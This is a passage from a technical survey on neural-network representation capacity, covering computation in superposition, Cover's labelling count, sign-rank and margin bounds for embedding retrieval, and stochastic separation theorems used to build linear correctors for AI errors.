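Li and colleagues assume random representation vectors and calculate how many dimensions the state needs for all pairs to be read correctly on a typical input. When k is much smaller than m, the answer is about 8k ln m for a threshold of 3/2 and 2k ln m for the best threshold. The best threshold is higher than 3/2 because far more pairs have one active feature than two. Keeping the *expected number* of errors near zero takes twice as many dimensions, since one unusually large reading can cause errors in many pairs at once.

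This method uses a separate unit for each pair, or about 500 billion units for a million features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues share neurons among pairs instead. They connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and give it a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of its features are active. They read the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both features.

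Other active features can make some of these neurons fire incorrectly. Each feature connects to a given neuron with probability about log²m/√d, so each pair of features shares about log⁴m neurons, but a third feature connects to only a small fraction of them. The average over the shared neurons therefore stays close to the right answer when few features are active.

For a fixed k and error, the number of neurons needs to grow only as a power of log m if each input feature has its own coordinate, and roughly as √m if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Both results describe growth at very large m. Shi and colleagues calculate that the factor log⁸m in the first bound is about 25 billion for a million features.

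Hänni and colleagues also prove that a layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable, with an error of about 1/√d. A successful probe for a combination of features is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that combination.

### How errors build up and how thresholds clear them

Each layer passes its errors on to the next. If every layer tripled the error in its readings, an initial error of 0.01 would grow to 0.81 after four layers, which is too large to tell 0 from 1. Hänni and colleagues note that the error in their construction may grow exponentially in this way.

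Later layers can fail to combine two features even when each is classified correctly. Hänni and colleagues show that two features can each be linearly separable while no further layer of ReLU neurons makes their AND separable, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small. If the readings are instead close to 0 or 1, later layers can combine them reliably.

Two ReLUs are enough to clean up a reading r. The function

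2·ReLU(r − 1/4) − 2·ReLU(r − 3/4)

is exactly 0 for readings below 1/4 and exactly 1 for readings above 3/4. But a layer with d neurons has no room to do this separately for m features. Hänni and colleagues design a correction layer that works on the features in superposition and reduces small errors by a large factor, provided m is at most about d^1.5.

Networks that alternate correction layers with layers that compute ANDs can simulate logical circuits many layers deep on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. For a circuit with m features per layer, at most k of them active, the network needs about m^(2/3)·k² neurons per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. At realistic sizes, this may not save any neurons compared with using one per feature. For a million features with 20 active, the formula gives 4 million neurons.

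*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a different code that makes noise easier to remove. Each feature is assigned a random set of neurons, and a neuron's correct value is the number of active features that use it. This is always a whole number, usually 0 or 1. As long as the noise in each neuron stays below 1/4, the network can round the d neurons directly, without handling the m features one by one.

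To compute an AND, the network sends both input features to the set of neurons assigned to the output. A bias of −1 turns the totals 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and −1, and the ReLU keeps only the 1. The next steps average over each output's neurons, encode the results again and round away the noise. The result is exact, so the network can chain any number of these computations without accumulating errors.

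### How much d neurons can compute

When at most two inputs are active, Adler and Shavit's network computes any m′ chosen ANDs using on the order of √m′·log m′ neurons. Allowing k active inputs multiplies the neuron count by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m. For k = 20, k·2ᵏ alone is about 21 million, so the construction is practical only for very sparse inputs.

They also prove, by counting the possible tasks, that no design can do much better. There are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs among a million features, so specifying one pair takes about 39 bits, and an ordered list of a million pairs takes about 39 million bits. The network's weights have to contain this information, because different lists require different outputs. A single d × d weight matrix with 8 bits per weight can hold 39 million bits only if d is at least about 2,200.

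In general, if the number of layers and the bits per weight are fixed, d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d new features, even though a d-dimensional state can store exponentially many. The bound holds even if the network may err on a fixed fraction of test inputs, as long as that fraction is below one half.

The shared-neuron construction of Hänni and colleagues does not contradict this limit, even though it computes about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons and the limit for that many outputs is more than m. Shi and colleagues explain why. Adler and Shavit require one architecture to be able to produce any requested list of outputs, and specifying the list takes many bits. Computing all the pairs is one fixed task, and the counting argument does not apply to a single task. In addition, the vectors that read the result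 determine which pair is used, and the construction's neuron count excludes these vectors.

### Whether training finds these solutions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. In the best-known test case, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. Its error was lower than if it had computed 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as a sign that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

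Shi and colleagues recount that Bhagat and colleagues then found another explanation for the network's advantage. A connection that bypassed the hidden layer had mixed a small linear combination of the other features into each target, and the network was fitting this mixture. The advantage disappeared when the mixture was removed.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) raises a similar concern that, in earlier toy models with a hidden layer narrower than their input, computation in superposition is hard to distinguish from simpler kinds of compression. The paper's own toy model of the all-pairs AND task produced dense circuits, unlike the sparse ones in the 2024 constructions.

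In the latest work, *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the bypass and changed the measure of error that training minimises. With the usual squared error, the network still learned only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily, including those from leaving a feature unlearned. One error of 1 adds as much to the total as four errors of 1/2 when errors are squared, but four times as much when they are raised to the fourth power. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

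The trained network resembles the 2024 constructions. Each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activity onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. A simplified version, with the same sets of neurons but only three adjustable numbers, had 1.13 times the trained network's error, compared with 28 times when half the features were ignored.

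Borobia and colleagues found the same dependence on the training objective in 400 small networks. When the networks were trained on squared error, yes-or-no readings of some feature could fail with just one feature active. When they were trained on the fourth power of the error, failures became possible only at about 4.5 active features in the narrowest networks and 10.5 in the widest, which had 400 neurons.

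These results make it likely that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in small networks with a suitable objective. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's solution is approximate, since the network systematically underestimates active features, which limits crosstalk on the inactive ones. The network also has just one hidden layer, so the result cannot show whether training produces the error correction that deep networks would need.

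## Which sets of classifications a space can support

In the last two sections, each classifier received features only as parts of a sum. In this section, the inputs are arbitrary points, such as photographs, and many linear classifiers label the same points, each in its own way. As with the users' queries in MatchPlus, adding a classifier does not change the others' answers, but some labellings may be impossible for any linear classifier.

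### How many labellings are possible

P points have 2ᴾ possible yes-or-no labellings. In 1965 Thomas Cover calculated how many of them a linear classifier with threshold zero can produce. As *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states the result, the number is

2·[C(P−1, 0) + C(P−1, 1) + … + C(P−1, d−1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The points have to be in general position, meaning that no d or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Random points practically always meet this condition.

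*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains how the formula follows from adding the points one at a time. Every labelling of the old points extends to a new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some classifier that produces it has a boundary through the new point, because a slight tilt can then put the point on either side. The normals of such classifiers are perpendicular to the new point, so they lie in a space of d − 1 dimensions. The count for P + 1 points in d dimensions is therefore the count for P points in d dimensions plus the count for P points in d − 1 dimensions. In the plane, this gives 4 labellings of two points, 6 of three and 8 of four.

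The share of labellings that a classifier can produce equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads. If P is at most d, this is certain, so every labelling is possible. At P = 2d the share is exactly half. In high dimensions it falls so abruptly around this point that *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) compares it to a step. For d = 1,000 the shares are:

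| Number of points P | Share of labellings a linear classifier can produce |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | all |
| 1,500 | all but about 4 in 10³⁹ |
| 1,900 | 98.9% |
| 2,000 | 50% |
| 2,100 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | about 3 in 10⁷⁶ |

If one draws 10³⁶ random labellings of 1,500 points, there is a more than 99 percent probability that linear classifiers can produce every one of them. With 3,000 points, linear classifiers can produce almost none of the random labellings, but the total number is so large that they can still produce more than 10⁸²⁷. A useful property such as "contains a cat" does not label photographs at random, so a linear classifier may be able to detect it in far more than 2d photographs, where d is the dimension of the space.

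An adjustable threshold adds the equivalent of one dimension, since it has the same effect as appending a coordinate of 1 to every input.

Real data often occupy only part of the space. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that the number of dimensions the data span then replaces d. If the 1,500 points all lie in a 500-dimensional subspace, and are in general position within it, the proportions of possible and impossible labellings swap. Only about 4 labellings in 10³⁹ are then possible, even though the space still has 1,000 dimensions. For data spread over several subspaces, Häberle and Bölcskei prove that most labellings become impossible once the number of points passes twice the dimension of the smallest subspace.

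### Choosing the inputs to suit the labels

Cover's count assumes the points are fixed, but a neural network learns where to put its inputs. Suppose a table has one row for each of m classifiers, one column for each of P inputs, and a yes or no in every cell. The sign-rank of the table is the smallest number of dimensions in which we can choose a normal vector for each classifier and a position for each input so that their inner product is positive for every yes and negative for every no.

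Alon, Frankl and Rödl showed in 1985 that almost every random square table needs a number of dimensions proportional to its number of rows. Low-dimensional vectors have too few adjustable numbers to produce most tables. In d dimensions, the vectors for a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns have 2,000·d adjustable numbers, and each of the table's million answers is the sign of a simple polynomial in these numbers. Warren's theorem limits how many sign patterns such polynomials can produce. For d = 68, they can produce fewer than one in 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ of the possible tables.

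Cover's count gives an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed in the same case. With 1,000 inputs in general position in 570 dimensions, the probability that a random labelling is not linearly separable is about 5 in a million. All 1,000 random labellings are therefore linearly separable more than 99 percent of the time. A typical table of this size needs more than 68 dimensions and at most about 570.

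The counting argument shows that difficult tables are common but does not identify one. Forster's bound of 2002 does this for particular tables. Write the table as a matrix A of +1s and −1s, and let ‖A‖ be the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. Then

sign-rank ≥ √(mP)/‖A‖.

The bound is strongest for Hadamard matrices, square tables in which any two rows agree in exactly half the columns. For these, ‖A‖ is the square root of the number of rows, so a Hadamard matrix with 4,096 rows needs at least 64 dimensions. For a random table with 1,000 rows, ‖A‖ is about 63 and the bound is only 16, compared with 68 from counting. Computing the sign-rank exactly is NP-hard (*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, 2025), so bounds are usually the only option for large tables.

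### When each item has few positive labels

Random tables have a yes in about half their cells. In practice, most items have only a few of the possible labels, and such tables need far fewer dimensions. Alon, Frankl and Rödl proved that if each item has at most k positive labels, 2k + 1 dimensions are enough for any number of classifiers.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, set out the construction, which uses points on the moment curve (1, t, t², …):

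1. Assign each classifier a different number t and give it the normal (1, t, t², …, t²ᵏ).
2. Treat the 2k + 1 entries of an item's vector as the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k. The inner product of the item with a classifier's normal is then the value of this polynomial at the classifier's t.
3. For each label the item should have, put one root of the polynomial just below that classifier's t and another just above it. This takes at most 2k roots, and a polynomial of degree 2k can have any 2k roots we like.
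4. Choose the overall sign so that the polynomial is positive between the two roots of each pair and negative elsewhere. Exactly the right classifiers then say yes.

An item needs one root for each time its answer changes along the sequence of classifiers. If its positive labels all belong to consecutive classifiers, two roots are enough, however many labels there are. Ordering the classifiers so that the answers change less often can therefore reduce the number of dimensions needed.

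If every combination of up to k labels can occur and there are more than 2k classifiers, 2k dimensions are not enough with a threshold of zero. Any 2k + 1 normals in 2k dimensions are linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero weight. If an item got a yes from the classifiers with positive weights and a no from the rest, the same weighted sum of its inner products with the normals would be positive. That sum must be zero, so this labelling is impossible. Reversing the signs of all the weights gives a second impossible labelling, and at least one of the two has no more than k positive labels.

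This dimension does not depend on the number of classifiers. For a million possible labels with at most 20 per item, 41 dimensions are enough. Garg and colleagues proved that correct answers require almost k² dimensions when each item's vector has to be a sum of fixed feature vectors. The moment curve avoids this limit because each item's vector can be chosen freely to suit its combination of labels.

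For k = 1, we can replace the curve with a circle. Suppose 1,000 classes have normals evenly spaced around the unit circle, and each item's vector equals the normal of its class. An item scores 1 with its own classifier and at most cos(0.36°), or about 0.99998, with any other. A threshold of 0.99999 therefore classifies every item correctly, so 1,000 classifiers can coexist in a plane even though neighbouring normals are almost parallel.

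### What near-orthogonality adds

Classifiers can therefore coexist without near-orthogonality. On the circle, however, the right and wrong scores differ by only 2 × 10⁻⁵. With unit-length vectors and a threshold halfway between the two scores, the margin is half that difference, or 10⁻⁵. Lengthening an item's vector by a few thousandths of a percent is enough to make the neighbouring classifiers accept it too. In the 16-bit half-precision format that many neural networks use, 0.99998 rounds to 1, so the right and wrong scores become identical.

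If the 1,000 normals are perpendicular, an item scores 1 with its own classifier and 0 with the others, so the margin is 1/2. If they are nearly perpendicular, with a largest cosine of μ, the margin is at least (1 − μ)/2. A thousand random directions in 768 dimensions have a largest cosine of about 0.17, so the margin is at least about 0.41. This is about 40,000 times the margin on the circle.

The margin shrinks as items have more labels, even when the classifiers' normals are perpendicular. The best vector for an item with k labels is the sum of the k corresponding normals, scaled to length one. It scores 1/√k with each of those k classifiers and 0 with the others, so a threshold halfway between the two scores gives a margin of 1/(2√k), or 0.11 for 20 labels.

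No arrangement can do much better if every combination of k out of m labels can occur. Suppose that every item's right scores exceed its wrong scores by at least g. The average of the item's k normals minus the average of the other normals is then at least g long. Averaged over all the combinations, the squared length of this difference is at most m²/(k(m − 1)(m − k)), so

g ≤ m/√(k(m − 1)(m − k)).

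When m is much larger than k, this is about 1/√k. *R²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, by Wang, Yin and colleagues, gives the formula, which holds in any number of dimensions.

The moment curve has a much smaller margin, which Bangachev and colleagues guarantee to be at least (2m)^(−2k)·(2k)^(−1/4). For 1,000 classifiers and two labels per item, this bound is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. For the million labels with 20 per item, it is about 10⁻²⁵², so no practical computer arithmetic or physical measurement could use those 41 dimensions.

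A large margin also means that the vectors do not need many dimensions. As Bangachev and colleagues recount, Ben-David, Eiron and Simon (2002) showed that if a table has an arrangement with margin γ in any number of dimensions, its sign-rank is at most of order

log(mP)/γ².

The proof starts with an arrangement that has margin γ and uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma to map it into fewer dimensions. If enough dimensions remain, the map changes every inner product by less than γ, so all the signs stay the same.

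If the table contains every combination of k out of m labels, the bound grows as k² log m. One factor of k comes from the squared margin and the other from the number of combinations. Bangachev and colleagues remove the second factor and keep nearly all of the margin. They map only the m normals into the smaller space, then prove that a suitable vector for each item exists there. This reduces the number of dimensions to order k log m, or log(m)/γ² in general. They also prove that order k log(m/k) dimensions are necessary to keep the margin within a constant factor of the best possible.

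Some tables do not allow a large margin in any number of dimensions. If the margin is γ, each inner product multiplied by its label (+1 or −1) is at least γ, so the mP products sum to at least γmP. For vectors of length one, this sum is at most ‖A‖·√(mP), so γ is at most ‖A‖/√(mP).

For the Hadamard matrix with 4,096 rows, this limit on the margin is 1/64. Using the rows, scaled to length one, as normals and the coordinate axes as inputs reaches the limit. The normals are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the inputs, yet every input is only 1/64 from every boundary. Perpendicular normals therefore give a large margin only if each input can line up well with the normals of its labels, which is easiest when the input has few labels.

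### Returning the right set of documents

As in MatchPlus, each query in a modern search engine acts as a linear classifier that should accept only the relevant documents. An embedding model computes the query and document vectors, and the engine returns the documents with the largest inner products. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the dimension of the vectors limits which sets of documents the engine can return.

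Weller and colleagues first based their argument on sign-rank. If the relevance table has sign-rank r, a model that ranks every relevant document above every irrelevant one needs at least r − 1 dimensions, and r dimensions are always enough. But if each query has at most k relevant documents, placing the documents on the moment curve shows that the sign-rank is at most 2k + 1, however many documents there are. In a revision, they moved the sign-rank proof to an appendix and based the main argument on the margin.

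If every set of k out of P documents is the right answer to some query, and all the answers have margin γ, the vectors of any two queries must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries then do not overlap. Comparing their total volume with that of the ball containing them all gives

d ≥ log C(P, k)/log(1 + 1/γ).

With a million documents and γ = 0.1, Weller and colleagues calculate a minimum of 12 dimensions for k = 2, 425 for k = 100 and 3,296 for k = 1,000. The last two figures are misleading because no number of dimensions could provide that margin. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2 between relevant and irrelevant scores, but the formula from Wang and colleagues limits the gap to about 0.1 for k = 100. With the largest possible margin for k = 100, about 0.05, the bound requires at least 335 dimensions.

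Weller and colleagues also adjusted query and document vectors directly, without a language model, so that every pair of documents was the answer to some query. They added documents until the optimisation failed, which happened beyond about 47 documents in 12 dimensions, 120 in 20 and 626 in 45. Extending a cubic curve fitted to these results suggested a limit of 1.7 million documents in 768 dimensions and 250 million in 4,096.

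These limits come largely from the training method, since pairs of documents need only five dimensions, however many documents there are. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two loss functions, the measures of error that training minimises. The required dimension again grew with the number of documents under InfoNCE, which Weller and colleagues had used, but stayed close to five under a sigmoid loss, which scores each query–document pair separately.

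To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents, each listing things a fictional person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?" Each query has two relevant documents from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only the 46 documents.

The table shows recall, the percentage of relevant documents a system returned, when it could return 2 or 100 documents. The first three systems represent each document with a single vector. GTE-ModernColBERT uses one vector for each word or part of a word, and BM25 matches keywords.

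| System | All documents, 2 returned | All documents, 100 returned | 46 documents, 2 returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding, 4,096 dimensions | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| Gemini Embedding, 3,072 dimensions | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Promptriever, 4,096 dimensions | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The task is simple for a model that can read the documents and the queries together. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when it received them with the 46 documents. Keyword matching does well mainly because the queries and documents use the same words. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the documents with synonyms, BM25's recall fell by 89 percent, more than any other system's.

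Some of Weller and colleagues' results suggest that the trained models failed for a reason other than the dimension of their vectors. Directly optimised vectors needed only 12 dimensions to solve the 46-document version of the test, while the trained models failed on it with thousands of dimensions. One model, after training on the test queries themselves, returned 85.5 percent of the relevant documents in its top two results with only 32 dimensions. After training on similar queries about other things, it found at most 11.2 percent, even with 1,024 dimensions and 100 documents returned. Larger vectors did usually give better results, which Weller and colleagues took as evidence for a limit set by dimension.

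Later work supports this reading. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the 2k + 1 result to show that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT. Wang and colleagues also rule out a lack of geometric capacity as the cause, and found that simple embedding methods fitted to the dataset could outperform the language-model embeddings Weller and colleagues tested.

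Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, measured the capacity of existing document collections by keeping the document vectors fixed and searching for the best vector for each query. They used 20 datasets from LIMIT and two other benchmarks. On nearly all of them, the best query vectors reached a recall of at least 95 percent, even with a small model's 768-dimensional document vectors. The main exception was a dataset whose queries have a median of 529 relevant documents, which fits the theory, since the dimension required can grow with the number of relevant documents. Query vectors that a model computed from the query text rarely reached 50 percent.

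A version of Qwen3 Embedding fine-tuned by Wikum and colleagues learned LIMIT's training queries perfectly but reached a recall of only 6.8 percent on new ones. The same 46 documents were relevant in both cases, so the model had failed to learn where to place new queries. A model with several vectors per document reached 99.8 percent on the same new queries.

Wikum and colleagues also construct a task in which this kind of learning is provably hard. The right documents depend on whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords, so changing a single word can change the answer completely. A small ReLU network can place every query correctly, but a learner that can use only averages over the training data needs exponentially many averages to do better than chance.

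Using several vectors per document helps in practice. *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports a recall of 91.4 percent on the 46-document version of LIMIT, compared with 54.3 percent for the best single-vector model. In some cases, the advantage comes from geometry and not only from learning. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, construct relevance tables that require exponential size to rank correctly with single vectors but only polynomial size with several vectors per document. The moment-curve construction implies that this can happen only if some queries have a very large number of relevant documents, whereas each query in LIMIT has two.

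## Separating one point from a very large random set

Cover's count implies that linear classifiers can produce almost none of the possible labellings of a set with far more than 2d points. But in high dimensions, a linear classifier can usually accept one point of a random set and reject all the others, even if the size of the set grows exponentially with d. Alexander Gorban, Ivan Tyukin and their colleagues call results of this kind stochastic separation theorems. They propose such classifiers as a way to correct individual mistakes of AI systems, and as an explanation for brain cells that respond to a single person.

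Part of this was known earlier. According to *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018), Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 that up to about 2^(d/2) random points in a ball can all be separated from one another in this way, and Donoho and Tanner later found a similar result for normally distributed points. In 2016, Gorban and Tyukin's group added that one can write down the separating hyperplane directly from the point, without searching for it.

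### A rule made from the point itself

To single out a point x, use x as the normal and accept an input z if ⟨x, z⟩ > α⟨x, x⟩, where α is a number below 1. The point x always passes, since its own score is ⟨x, x⟩. The rule rejects every other point y of the set if

⟨x, y⟩ ≤ α⟨x, x⟩.

If this holds for every pair of points in a set, the set is Fisher-separable with threshold α. The name refers to Fisher's linear discriminant, a 1936 classifier that takes this form after the data are preprocessed.

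The simplest case is a set of random unit vectors. Since ⟨x, x⟩ is 1, the rule for x fails on y only if their cosine exceeds α. Gorban and colleagues approximate the probability of this as

p ≈ (1 − α²)^((d−1)/2) / (α√(2π(d − 2))).

For d = 100 and α = 0.5, p is about 5 in 100 million. The probability that x's rule wrongly accepts at least one of P other points is at most P times p, so with 99 percent probability x is separable from about 190,000 others. Requiring every point to be separable from all the rest limits the set to about 600 points, because all P²/2 pairs must be separable. Raising α to 0.9 increases this limit to about 5 × 10¹⁷.

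Separability requires far fewer dimensions than near-orthogonality, because α can be close to 1. The table shows the number of dimensions at which every pair among 10,000 random unit vectors meets each condition with 99 percent probability.

| Condition on every pair | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Cosine at most 0.9 | 25 |
| Cosine at most 0.5 | about 140 |
| Cosine between −0.1 and 0.1 | about 4,000 |

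Points of equal length can be separated without high dimension. With α close enough to 1, the rule works for any set of distinct unit vectors, even in the plane, as with the thousand classifiers around a circle. High dimension allows α to be well below 1, which leaves a wide gap between the chosen point's score and all the others. It also makes separation possible for points of different lengths, where a long vector could otherwise score higher than a short one under the rule meant to pick out the short one.

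*One-Trial Correction of Legacy AI Systems and Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban, Burton and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that set α to 1 and counted how many of 10,000 points of varying length the rule could single out. For normally distributed points, the median share was 16 percent in 10 dimensions, 77 percent in 20 and 98 percent in 30, even though two random directions in 30 dimensions still have a typical cosine of 0.18.

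### Points in a ball

For points inside a ball of radius 1, a short geometric argument replaces the formula for the sphere. Rearranging ⟨x, y⟩ > α⟨x, x⟩ shows that x's rule wrongly accepts y exactly when

|x − y/(2α)| < |y|/(2α).

So the classifier fails to separate x from y only if x lies in the ball centred at y/(2α) whose surface passes through the origin. This ball has radius at most 1/(2α), so it fills at most a fraction 1/(2α)ᵈ of the unit ball. If x is drawn uniformly from the unit ball, the probability that the classifier fails to separate it from at least one of P other points is at most P/(2α)ᵈ.

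This proof works for any arrangement of the other points, even the worst case, provided they are placed before x is drawn. It requires α to be above 0.5, because at 0.5 the excluded ball can be as large as the unit ball, which makes the bound useless.

In 2016 Gorban, Burton and colleagues calculated that in 50 dimensions a random point of the ball is separable from a billion others with probability 0.996. *Stochastic Separation Theorems* (Gorban and Tyukin, 2017) gave a stronger guarantee that covers all the points at once. With a probability above 99 percent, each of 2.7 million random points in 100 dimensions is separable from all the others.

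They also showed that two linear rules joined by AND can separate a point from a much larger random set than one rule can. In d dimensions, if the first rule wrongly accepts fewer than d points, a second can usually reject them all, because a linear rule can produce any labelling of so few points in general position. In 100 dimensions, the probability that two rules fail to separate a random point from 7 × 10¹⁶ others is below 5 in a billion.

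Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, replaced several of these estimates with exact ones. For two random points in a ball and α = 1, the probability that the first one's rule accepts the second is exactly 1/2^(d+1). This raises the 2.7 million points in 100 dimensions to 1.6 × 10¹⁴, and for a larger set the expected number of failing pairs would exceed 0.01. Their guarantees for separating every point in 100 dimensions with 99 percent probability include:

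| Distribution of the points | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even in a ball | 1,287 | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Normal | 794 | 93,806 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |

Normally distributed points do worse because their lengths vary more, and a short vector is easier to outscore.

For points with independent coordinates between 0 and 1, the 2017 theorem was too weak for practical use. Even with the most favourable variance, it guaranteed separability for only 141 points in 500 dimensions. The version by Grechuk and colleagues guarantees it for 48 million in the same case. This precision matters to researchers who estimate a dataset's dimension from how separable its points are, because a bound whose exponent is off by a factor of two makes the estimated dimension off by the same factor.

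### Which distributions allow it

The theorems require that very long vectors be rare and that no region of tiny volume contain a large share of the points. The second condition is loose. In 100 dimensions with α = 0.8, a random point is separable from any 828,180 fixed points in the ball with 99 percent probability, even if the distribution's density is in places up to 3 × 10¹² times that of a uniform distribution.

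The first condition is stricter. The tails of the normal distribution are thin enough for the number of separable points to grow exponentially with d. If the tails shrink only as fast as exp(−|x|), the guaranteed number grows exponentially with √d, and Grechuk and colleagues give an example in which the number cannot grow much faster.

The points need not all come from the same distribution. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues dropped this assumption because new data often differ from old data, a point they credit to Geoffrey Hinton.

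Data that lie close to a low-dimensional surface can fail the second condition, even if each point has many coordinates. Clusters cause the same problem, since points in a tight cluster far from the mean all have similar directions and lengths. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues recommend first sorting the points into clusters, then separating each point from the rest of its cluster, with the cluster's centre as the origin.

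Another theorem covers points that start in any arrangement, however clustered, and then move by a random amount. Grechuk and colleagues apply it to 100,000 points in a unit ball. They find that 1,000 dimensions are enough to separate them all with probability 0.9998 if each point moves to a random place within a distance of 1/2. If each moves by at most 1/10, the theorem needs about 20,000 dimensions for a probability of 0.96.

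The rule can fail in any number of dimensions when points are dependent. Suppose that x shares some of y's coordinates, measured from the mean, and has zeros elsewhere, as with x = (1, 0, 1, 0) and y = (1, 1, 1, 1). Both ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨x, x⟩ are then 2, so x's rule accepts y for every α below 1. Grechuk and colleagues use random points of this kind as a counterexample. The same failure occurs when representations are sums of feature vectors. If "cat" and "happy" have perpendicular representation vectors, a rule made from a text that is only about cats also accepts every happy text about cats.

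Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues tested the theory on 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. A network called FaceNet turned each photograph into 128 numbers, and they kept 57 combinations of those numbers that had substantial variance.

| Threshold α | Photos whose rule accepts any other photo | Photos whose rule accepts another person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4,058 | 55 |
| 0.9 | 751 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 5 |

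Some of the remaining failures at 0.99 came from two pairs of identical photographs mislabelled in the dataset as different people.

Most photographs are therefore separable, but not nearly as easily as random points in 57 dimensions. After scaling all the vectors to length one, the authors compared the failure rate with the formula for the sphere. The photographs behaved like random points in only 14 to 16 dimensions, or 19 to 27 if one ignores confusions between photographs of the same person. (This measure of dimension depends on rare large cosines, unlike the effective dimension based on the average squared cosine.)

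### Correcting a system's known errors

Retraining a large AI system to fix one mistake is expensive and can introduce new mistakes. Gorban and Tyukin's group proposes leaving the system unchanged and adding a corrector, a linear classifier that detects the situation in which the mistake occurred. When it does, a separate rule replaces the system's answer. The corrector should be simple and quick to build, leave correct answers unchanged, and allow later corrections without undoing earlier ones.

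Each situation is a vector that can include the system's input, its internal signals and its output. Building a corrector for an error x takes four steps:

1. Subtract the mean of all the vectors.
2. Find the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of one another, and drop those with very little variance.
3. Divide each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation. This is called whitening, and it makes the variance the same in every direction.
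4. Accept a new vector z if ⟨x, z⟩ > α⟨x, x⟩ in the new coordinates.

In the original coordinates, the normal is the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between x and the mean, which is Fisher's formula.

The rule sometimes works only after the data are whitened. Suppose the data have mean zero and variances of 25 and 1 along two axes, the error is at (5, 3) and an ordinary point is at (10, 0). The error scores 34 and the ordinary point scores 50, so the rule would accept both. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 5, which moves the points to (1, 3) and (2, 0). The scores are then 10 and 2, so any α between 0.2 and 1 separates them.

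Fisher's formula needs only one pass through the data and one matrix inversion. Training a support vector machine, a standard method that searches for the best separating hyperplane, takes time that grows at least as fast as the square of the number of points.

Gorban, Burton and colleagues tested this on a neural network that detects pedestrians. They had trained it on 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without, and used the 4,096 outputs of a late layer as each image's vector. They chose 25 false alarms at random and built a separate corrector for each.

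Without whitening, the correctors removed the false alarms but also rejected an average of 2.1 percent of the 114,000 real pedestrians, or about 2,400 images. After whitening, using only 50 of the 4,096 directions, each corrector removed its false alarm without rejecting any pedestrians. The pedestrian images were training images, and the correctors' covariance matrix came from the same training data.

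A single corrector could also remove 25 false alarms at once, but 50 directions were no longer enough for perfect separation, which required more than 87. The authors explain that a hyperplane meant for many errors has to pass closer to the centre of the data than one meant for a single error, so more ordinary points lie beyond it.

### What happens as correctors accumulate

Every corrector adds a small risk of a false alarm. Suppose a system has 10,000 correctors with α = 0.5, and its vectors behave like random unit vectors in 100 dimensions. An ordinary input then triggers at least one of them with probability at most 10,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁸, or about one in 2,000.

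Real data can be much less favourable. Among the face vectors of length one, a rule with α = 0.8 accepts another randomly chosen photograph with probability 0.000076. If 10,000 correctors had the same false-alarm rate, an ordinary input would trigger 0.76 of them on average. But nearly all the photographs accepted in the face data show the same person as the photograph the rule was built for. If we count only photographs of other people, the average would be about 0.002. Accumulated correctors are therefore safe only if the inputs most similar to an error tend to be errors too.

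The group has suggested several ways to organise many correctors. One is a cascade, in which a second corrector corrects the combined output of the system and its first corrector. Another groups similar errors into clusters, gives each cluster a corrector, and adds a dispatcher that sends each input only to the corrector for the nearest cluster.

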